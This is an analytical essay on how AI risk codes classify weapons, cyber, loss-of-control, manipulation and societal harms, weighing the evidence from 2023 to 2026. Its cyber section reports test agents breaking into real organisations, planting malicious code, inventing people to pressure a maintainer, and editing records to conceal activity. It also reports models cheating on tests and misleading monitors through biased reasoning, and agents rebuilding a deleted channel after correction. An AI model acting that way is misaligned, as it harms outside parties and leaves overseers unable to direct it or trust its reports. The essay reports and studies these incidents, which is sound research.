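| Kind of weapon | Main obstacle besides knowledge | Reach of the harm | Public evidence on help from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Controlled materials and safe handling | Usually local | Some tests, far fewer than for biology |
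| Biological | Laboratory skill and equipment | Can spread between people and countries | Many knowledge tests and several trials, with mixed results |
| Radiological | A strong radioactive source | Usually local | Almost none |
| Nuclear | Fissile material and large facilities | A city or more | Almost none, partly because of secrecy |

Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly supported work towards chemical weapons "in small ways" during tests in which they operated a computer. This is evidence that the models sometimes help with such work, but it doesn't establish that the help would have been useful to a chemist.

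Bengio and colleagues have a section on biological and chemical risks but none on nuclear or radiological ones. Companies sometimes use the label "CBRN" for narrower work. The CBRN chapter of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 focuses on biological threats, and the same chapter of the *Claude 4.1 System Card* lists only biological results. In February 2026, Anthropic still used the CBRN heading for Claude Opus 4.6, but in a risk report that month it named its threat models after chemical and biological weapons only.

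A reader who sees that a company has "assessed CBRN risk" could believe that someone tested the model on nuclear weapons. The label also groups together weapons that AI could affect differently. If a biology student has the materials but lacks the know-how, good advice might remove the main obstacle. A group that wants a nuclear bomb would still need fissile material, as OpenAI has argued. AI could matter more to a government that already has fissile material.

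Grouping the four kinds of weapon has practical advantages. A developer can train a model to refuse requests about all of them, and emergency services often plan for them together. Keeping all four on the list also obliges a company to consider nuclear risk before setting it aside. But a risk assessment should give a separate finding for each kind of weapon, and state where nobody has run a test.

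The boundary of the category is also questionable, because neither the Hiroshima code's seven risks nor the EU code's four specified risks includes conventional weapons. Anthropic describes six cases of work on conventional weapons or their supply in 2026. In one, a cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success.

### The sceptics and the precautionary reply

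Sceptics accept that a pandemic would be terrible but doubt that AI makes one much more likely. Much of the information is already online, and an attacker must still obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. Their best evidence is the laboratory trial, in which nearly everyone failed with or without AI.

Cases from real use are hard to interpret. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases of biological research that could contribute to weapons, and banned accounts. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that the company acknowledged that vaccine research can look very much like weapons research, and that it chose to err on the side of caution. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how many people are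 trying to build a weapon.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute the claim that hands-on skill is a reliable barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who made an explosive through complex chemical syntheses. The example shows what a determined person can learn, but making a virus requires different skills from making an explosive. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives their argument some support, because more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, a task experts had expected to be much harder. Most participants in both groups failed the later tasks.

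Advocates of precaution reply that evidence will always arrive late. Hong and colleagues finished their sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. The World Internet Conference cites a recent warning by international experts that advances in tasks such as pathogen design are lowering the expertise needed for misuse. The warning is expert opinion rather than measurement, but the argument for acting on it is that developers can relax a safeguard if the experts are wrong, while nobody can undo an outbreak.

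This is a good reason to keep biological weapons on the list, but a weaker one for any particular restriction. Filters can also block scientists' legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. Everyone can now use Fable with strong safeguards, and biomedical organisations can apply for access to the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026).

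In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with AI access gave no indication that they had trouble getting past the safeguards on 2025 models. Developers have since strengthened them, but Bengio and colleagues note that users can remove many safeguards from models whose weights anyone can download.

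## 2023 to 2026: the evidence on cyber-attack and loss of control

Cyber offence is much easier to measure than help with biological weapons, because researchers can lawfully build an imitation of a company's network and let a model attack it, while a realistic biological weapons test may be illegal. In 2023 the case for listing cyber offence and loss of control as risk categories still rested mostly on forecasts. By late 2026, testers had watched models complete long attacks, and a developer had documented spies using a model. Some tests had also gone wrong, with models entering the systems of real organisations, and those accidents are now the main evidence on loss of control.

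### Measuring a whole attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. A model works alone over many steps towards a goal, such as reaching protected data. This is harder than finding a single flaw in one program, because an intruder usually has to break into the network, move from machine to machine and deal with a new obstacle on each.

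In May 2026, AISI reported results for a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The model completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. An attacker can try more than once, and if attempts were independent, five attempts at the second range would have about an 83% chance of at least one success.

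Ten attempts are too few to estimate the true success rate precisely. Tests on a simulated network also can't show how a model would perform against a bank whose security staff are looking for intruders. AISI switches off developers' safety filters to measure the most a model can do, so its results overstate what a member of the public could do with a released version.

Cheating also makes the scores harder to interpret. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks, and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. A tester who looks only at the final answer may therefore record a shortcut as hacking skill.

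### Thirty targets

The best-known case of misuse dates from mid-September 2025, when Anthropic detected an espionage operation by what it called a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described the operation that November. The hackers used Claude to automate roughly 30 attacks on companies and governments, and AI did as much as 80% to 90% of the work, according to The Verge's *Hackers use Anthropic's AI model Claude once again*. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that Anthropic called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI.

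The percentage measures how much of the labour the model did, not how many of the 30 targets the hackers got into or what they took. If a similar campaign had once needed ten full-time hackers, it might now need one or two. The account comes from Anthropic, whose model the hackers used, and outsiders can't easily check either the percentage or the link to the Chinese state. Still, Anthropic had little to gain from inventing a report that spies had used its product successfully.

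Anthropic has continued to find such cases. Its September 2026 threat report describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and cyber operations are one of the seven areas of harm it covers. These reports include only the people a company catches. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer will never appear in them, so they can't show how common AI-assisted hacking is.

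### The same skill in defence

The Hiroshima code includes the caveat that hacking skills also have defensive uses, and developers now have to act on it. Along with Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity alliance with rival AI labs and other companies. The project was meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had a similarly capable model.

A head start helps only if the repairs reach the people who need them. Suppose a model finds a flaw in hospital booking software and the maker publishes a fix. A hospital that installs it the same day is safer than before, but one that waits three months may be worse off, because the fix shows attackers where the flaw was.

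Filters can also block authorised exercises, because early on these can look like crimes. Testers therefore usually turn the filters off. Anthropic checked some of the test runs that went wrong in 2026 and found that the filters on its public models would have stopped each one near the start, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. The models in the 2026 incidents ran without these filters, which are a second line of defence in ordinary use.

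### From self-copying to loss of control

The Hiroshima code's item on "self-replicating" models describes a mechanism that can occur without anyone losing control, such as when an engineer tells a model to copy itself to a backup server. A model can also escape supervision without copying itself, by hiding a mistake or continuing after an order to stop.

Later drafters shifted their focus from the mechanism to whether people can control the system. The 2024 Seoul text treated copying as one of several ways a model might evade oversight. The 2025 EU code focuses on whether people can still reliably direct, modify and shut down a model. People can lose each of these abilities separately. A model might act outside its instructions, undo a correction, or keep itself running when people try to shut it down.

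The wider definition made evidence much easier to find. An agent that deletes a file after its user told it not to has briefly escaped direction, but the user can still close the program. Such incidents don't automatically count as evidence for the much more extreme condition Bengio and colleagues use, in which nobody has a clear path to regaining control.

### Anthropic's four incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a longer assessment. All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must retrieve hidden data from a target computer. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left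 it open. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the outside world was real |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | Tested the evidence, misread it, then stopped once it recognised the mistake |
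| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in the same depth |

Anthropic first described the three July cases as closer to operational failures, in which the models had honestly mistaken the internet for part of the exercise. It withdrew that view in September and blamed two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, meaning they interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

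Part of the evidence for biased reasoning comes from a test in which Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results the model had seen during the incident, without the task that led up to them. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system. Anthropic also restarted the model from points within the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model acknowledge possible harm more often but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

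Anthropic found no sign that the models pursued goals beyond the assigned task, cooperated with each other or tried to conceal what they had done. It searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other incident as severe. Only 9.2 million of those records showed even possible signs of internet access, and a model without access cannot attack an outsider, so the total makes such incidents look rarer than they are.

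Anthropic found no single cause in training, but it identified one decision that probably contributed. When training Mythos 5, it left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, partly because employees found the version without them more usable. Anthropic now calls this a mistake.

The results of the monitoring check are more worrying for human control than the break-ins themselves. One monitor, which reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as unreal. Newer monitors that can halt a run reliably caught such behaviour. But supervisors who rely on a model's explanation of its conduct can be misled if that explanation is biased.

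### The British test

AISI had a separate incident between 25 and 28 July 2026, and this time the internet access was deliberate. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, a figure that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

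In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

This case involved two behaviours that Anthropic had not found in its own incidents. The first was concealment by editing the record. In the second, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts and material it had left behind. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the model's behaviour to be severe overreach and dishonesty.

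AISI found no resulting harm to anyone, and no attempt by the agent to break out of the test system or attack AISI's other computers. Its security team noticed unusual traffic and ended every run within about an hour. AISI admitted that faulty instructions had made the exercise look impossible in some runs, but in others the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly and still went outside the exercise.

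In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When asked separately, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples.

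Some of the model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were very poor. In about one answer in eight, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake environment, although the year was 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real, and found none. If the model had been honestly confused, it would probably have made errors in both directions.

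They then tested eight models on 100 invented scenarios. The share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider varied enormously. The table lists each developer's models from oldest to newest:

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
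| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

The low rates of the newer Anthropic models are encouraging, but those models were also much better at recognising alignment tests and may have behaved well for that reason. Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results it received were fabricated, so it may have treated the attack as harmless.

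Järviniemi and colleagues did not establish how the models would behave outside cyber exercises. Their analysis also relies heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives the models' behaviour.

### Meta, Google and OpenAI

Meta disclosed on 5 August that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had entered another organisation's systems during a test. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that the model also changed some of those systems. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) attributes the model's internet access to a configuration error by Irregular, the firm that ran the test with Meta.

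Cyber Daily reported that Irregular said this was the same fault Anthropic had already disclosed, and that it involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". A sandbox is a sealed environment for testing software. Irregular had an obvious interest in making the incident sound minor, but it also accepted that the test environment was at fault. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter to Meta that described the event as an autonomous attack and questioned the company's containment and monitoring.

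If Irregular is right, one fault explains both the Anthropic and Meta cases, so they are not independent evidence that test environments leak. They are better evidence about how models behave, because models from two developers encountered the same fault and both went on to attack third parties.

Google disclosed in September that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems, according to an NBC News report cited by Järviniemi and colleagues. They count the incident as further evidence that the problem isn't confined to one developer. The number of systems a model entered doesn't show whether it misunderstood the limits of its task or ignored them. Anthropic and AISI spent months trying to answer that question about Mythos 5.

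OpenAI's models, by contrast, found their own way out of an isolated environment before the break-in at Hugging Face. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, citing OpenAI's researchers, reports that the agents had for weeks used an internal software store as a message board to share credentials and divide up work. After OpenAI rebuilt the system, revoked the credentials and deleted the board, the agents re-created the board by another method. Of all the 2026 cases, this comes closest to resisting correction. But deleting a message board isn't the same as telling an agent to stop, and an agent trying to finish its task might rebuild a useful tool without "understanding" that anyone objected.

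### Loss of control, or bad tests?

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI models, sees the incidents as signs of a problem that is hard to fix. He told Scientific American that developers have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent this behaviour and still can't. On this view, the incidents confirm the category because capable models from several companies took unauthorised actions.

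The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disagrees. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told the magazine, adding that talk of machines going rogue may hide the human decisions behind the incidents. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that the causes differed: OpenAI's agents got out, Anthropic's and Meta's models were connected to the internet by accident, and AISI connected its models on purpose. In Martin's view, nobody was monitoring the models in any of these cases.

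The faulty set-ups explain how most of the models reached the internet, but they explain much less well what the models did there. Every model faced the same kind of exercise in the 100 simulated scenarios, yet the rate of attempted attacks ranged from zero to 60%. Some of that range may come from models that recognised the test, but a bad set-up alone would not produce it.

Mitchell's reading is much stronger on severity. The models were trying to solve exercises people had given them, with the usual filters off. Neither Anthropic nor AISI reported a model that resisted being switched off, and AISI ended its runs within an hour. The incidents are good evidence that people can fail to direct a capable agent. The evidence that models resisted correction is weak and comes mainly from the OpenAI message board and the edited record in the British case. The incidents provide no evidence of a lasting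 loss of control.

These incidents are reason enough to keep loss of control as a risk category and test for it, since an agent that is reckless today could do far more damage once it is more capable. Anthropic calls them "valuable warning shots" for this reason. However, a break-in during a test shouldn't be treated as a small-scale loss of control, because recklessness in pursuit of a task may never lead to a system that nobody can stop.

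### What would settle it

Repeating the exercises with clear limits and solvable tasks would help identify the cause of the unauthorised attacks. If the attacks disappeared, the set-ups would be mostly to blame. Anthropic has tried a related check outside hacking, using simulated software and data engineering work. Mythos 5 tried to leave its sandbox in 59% of those runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. So the behaviour isn't limited to models told to hack, and training may be able to remove it.

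Evidence from ordinary use would be stronger, because it couldn't be attributed to an artificial exercise. AISI reported in August that it had seen no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. In at least one related case, according to Anthropic (2026), a maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an autonomous agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack to make the maintainer reverse the decision. A single case can't show how often this happens. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for continuous monitoring after release, noting that Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour emerged only once Anthropic's own staff were using it.

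Independent investigators also matter, because Anthropic has been judging its own models and AISI has been judging its own test. METR has agreed to examine Anthropic's incidents with access to records and staff, and AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR.

The most direct test would be to cancel the task halfway through. A model that was only reckless about finishing the task should stop. If a model instead carried on, hid its work or kept its access to other people's computers, trying to complete the assigned task couldn't explain its behaviour. The result would mean little, however, if the model could tell that the cancellation was part of a test.

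## 2023 to 2026: the evidence on manipulation, democracy and harm to society

Researchers have to test manipulation on people, whereas they can test a model's hacking skills on an imitation network. Since 2024, manipulation studies have involved roughly 100,000 participants, compared with a few hundred in the published trials on biological weapons. The results are easy to misread because codes often put three different things under one heading, such as "disinformation" or "threats to democratic values": a model's power to change minds in conversation, campaigns that use a model to mislead the public, and lasting damage to elections or public trust. A model can be highly persuasive even if nobody uses it in a successful campaign, and a campaign can reach a million people without changing an election result.

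### Changing minds in nine minutes

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). In it, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 political issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

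The average set-up moved opinions by 9.4 points in about nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. For one model, GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

Tailoring the arguments to what the model knew about a user added less than half a point on average, a much smaller effect than many people had feared. A tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.6 points. Training a model specifically to persuade could add more, and it raised the effect of one small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The EU code would not apply to a propagandist who trains a model that small.

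The models persuaded mainly by making many checkable claims, and the more persuasive set-ups were less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was instructed to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, models made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a model instructed to invent information made more of them but was no more persuasive.

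Chatbots have a harder time persuading people about candidates than about policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Chatbots moved support for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is still more than political advertising usually achieves. About a third of the effect lasted a month. Across several countries, chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones.

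In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that models also out-persuaded skilled people, moving opinions by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held a model to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Its advantage therefore came from how much information it could supply, which suggests that limiting the length of political replies might reduce persuasion more than limiting a model's rhetorical skill.

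Opinions are also a poor guide to actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which a short conversation with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The EU code's definition of manipulation covers both "behaviour" and "beliefs", so a developer that measures only opinions leaves the effect on behaviour untested.

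### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

All of these researchers paid people to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people who used a chatbot for their own purposes.

Researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

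| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The single percentage point is well within the range of chance. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. The chatbot's passing remarks were also much less persuasive than open argument. Velez and colleagues estimated that the people they reached moved by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

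Weak models can't explain the result, because the platform ran one of the Claude Sonnet models that *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) had found more persuasive than models from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Users also noticed the persuasion. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried to persuade users this way would risk losing customers.

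The experiment covered one low-profile issue, and the participants knew they were in a study. It also used a restrained instruction, whereas a determined company could train a model to persuade. Even so, the experiment is the best available evidence on ordinary use, and it suggests that the other experiments overstate what a chatbot maker could do in secret. Those other experiments may be a better guide when the persuader starts the conversation. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that as campaigns use more chatbots, voters may hear false information or promises that the campaign doesn't endorse.

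### A hoax in Peru and seven invented journalists

An influence campaign needs an audience as well as persuasive power. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned Russian and Iranian accounts that used ChatGPT for such campaigns. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who employed them. The Russians used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

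NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes a Russian operation that had the widest reach of any OpenAI had found so far. Its operators reported that they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entry.

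AI had a small part in this. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors, and they could have carried out the hoax without it. They also took credit for events they hadn't caused, so their reports are poor evidence of their success.

The Iranian campaign depended more on AI. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. Roughly a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, although that figure doesn't show how many people read the articles. The campaign's social media comments attracted few views or replies. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago such an operation would have struggled much more to write text that legitimate outlets would publish.

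OpenAI rates influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content that stays within one community or platform, to 6, for a campaign that triggers a policy response or violence. None of five earlier operations scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* placed a campaign built around a fake think tank at the lower end of category 3. The campaign's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

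These ratings measure how far content spreads but not whether anyone believed it. They also don't cover people who run downloaded models, and neither do Anthropic's reports on hackers.

The day after early voting began in Texas in October 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes the video as linked to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its falsehoods. A voter who asked a neutral question could therefore have received false claims from a source that seemed impartial. A persuasion test or a ban on propagandists' accounts would not have caught this, because the tools had no instructions to persuade anyone.

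### Why nobody can show that AI decided an election

Studies of the 2024 elections found little AI-generated disinformation. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election and 11 in the French and EU elections. It found no evidence that they changed any result, according to Biometric Update's *Turing research discounts deepfake influence on elections as govts ramp up regulation*. In the United States, the News Literacy Project collected nearly 1,000 examples of misinformation about the presidential election and linked 6% of them to generative AI, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024).

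Those figures describe older technology. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project identified 220 AI-generated political advertisements with more than $137 million in spending behind them, up from $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026). Spending doesn't show how many votes the advertisements changed. After the vote, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) still described basic questions about the technology's reliability and effectiveness as open.

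Investigators have difficulty showing an effect on an election result even when they know exactly what voters saw. For example, a candidate might lead by 10,000 votes out of 2 million before a fake video about that candidate reaches 300,000 voters. If 1% of those voters switch to the rival, the lead shrinks by 6,000 votes and the candidate still wins, but if 2% switch, it shrinks by 12,000 and the rival wins. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it is too imprecise to distinguish these cases.

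No one can rerun the election without the video to measure its effect. The people who watched it also saw rival advertisements and talked to their families, and many may have disliked the candidate already. A study that finds no evidence of a changed result makes an enormous effect unlikely, but it can't rule out one large enough to decide a close race.

Damage to trust is harder still to attribute. Sam Stockwell, who led the Alan Turing Institute's research, remained worried about "the persistent erosion of confidence in what is real and what is fake". PetaPixel's account of the 2024 research gives some support for this, reporting that social media users mistook real photographs for AI-generated ones more often than the reverse. A politician who dismisses a genuine recording as fake relies on people making that mistake. But trust in politics can fall for many other reasons, and *Don't Panic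 Yet*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that alarm about AI could reduce trust in democracy. If so, a survey that finds falling trust may partly be measuring the effect of the warnings.

### Six harms to society

The evidence on the other societal harms varies greatly in strength, and is very good for discrimination. In 2025 Jiafu An and colleagues published a test in *PNAS Nexus* in which five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 361,000 CVs with randomly varied details. The models scored women higher, and Black men lower, than other candidates with similar qualifications. The researchers estimated that this could change a candidate's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points. If 100,000 Black men applied through such a system, a gap of two points would mean 2,000 fewer of them were hired. Random assignment makes this strong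 evidence about those five models, but newer ones have replaced them, and employers don't always follow a model's score.

The evidence on privacy shows that models can memorise personal data, but it is much less clear how many people this has harmed. In 2023 a team led by Milad Nasr spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and extracted more than 10,000 passages of its training data word for word, some with real people's contact details. They did this partly by asking the model to repeat a single word forever. Developers can block a particular trick like this one, but the data stay in the model.

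The harm is most certain for AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes, because making or sharing them is itself abuse. The United Nations panel reports that both now circulate more often and disproportionately harm women and children. The total number is unknown because many images circulate privately.

Harm to mental health is harder to assess. The panel links flattering chatbots to several severe incidents, including deaths. The deaths are documented, but a case report can't show that the person would otherwise have lived. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and many of them would have had a crisis anyway. In a trial published in 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 chatbot users for four weeks. The heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have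 led to heavy use.

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covered by Axios, found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

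The report calls AI a possible cause, and its figures can't establish more than that. The 1.5 million figure depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued. The decline began only weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, before most employers could have reorganised their work around it. Higher interest rates or excessive hiring during the pandemic could have produced a similar pattern. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare similar employers that adopted AI at different times.

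Concentration of power can be measured partly by each country's share of computing power. According to estimates cited by the United Nations panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has 15%, and all other countries together have 10%. These figures are good evidence that few countries control the means of building advanced AI. The panel's warning that this could enable "authoritarian capture" is a forecast about how someone might use that control.

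### Ranking by severity or by victims

The EU code lists all six harms only as examples that companies must draw on. Of the four risks that the code requires every signatory to assess, cyber-attacks have documented victims outside tests. Manipulation has had strong effects in experiments but little effect in the one long trial of everyday use. Models have taken unauthorised actions mostly in exercises, and nobody has publicly documented a mass-casualty attack that AI made possible. Companies therefore often have the weakest duties on the harms with the most evidence of victims.

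Much of this pattern arises because developers can test for only some harms before release. Testing a model alone would not reveal dependence that develops over months of use. The CV study shows that discrimination is the exception.

People who would rank risks by severity argue that society can correct most everyday harms. A biased hiring tool leads to complaints, perhaps a lawsuit, and then the tool is fixed, but an engineered pandemic might kill millions before anyone could respond. Rare disasters also leave little evidence in advance, so a list restricted to harms that have already happened will always omit them. Cyber-attack supports this view. When the G7 listed it as a risk in 2023, the case for including it rested largely on forecasts. Two years later, Anthropic caught spies using its model to automate attacks.

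The opposing argument starts with the people AI has already harmed. Estimates of the likelihood of a disaster that has not yet happened are largely guesses, while regulators can use documented cases to check whether a safeguard works. Some everyday harms are also irreversible, such as a death or the spread of a sexual image that strangers have copied. The EU code counts irreversible damage and wide reach as signs that a risk is systemic, and several of these harms have both.

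The severity of a possible harm is a good reason to test a model before release, which may be the last chance to prevent a catastrophe, while evidence of existing harm better supports monitoring the model afterwards and publishing the findings. A code could require both testing and monitoring without deciding which group of harms matters more.

Defenders of short lists also argue that other laws already cover many societal harms. This argument is strongest for sexual images of children, which are illegal in most countries, and for privacy, since European data protection law applies to model developers as well as to their customers. It is weaker for discrimination, because equality law mostly applies to the employer rather than the developer. But the same argument would exclude biological weapons, since making one is a crime almost everywhere. Codes list them anyway because a developer can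 withhold help before anyone commits the crime. That reasoning also supports a duty to stop a model from producing sexual images of children.

Existing law covers the remaining harms less well. A family can sue a chatbot's maker after a death, but it has to prove that the chatbot caused the death, and researchers haven't established that link in general. Competition law can restrain a dominant company, but not a government that uses AI to entrench itself. Few laws stop an employer from replacing staff with software. Because governments are responsible for retraining and unemployment insurance, a code for developers can reasonably leave out job losses, but declarations that governments address to themselves should include them.

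## What comparisons of whole documents show

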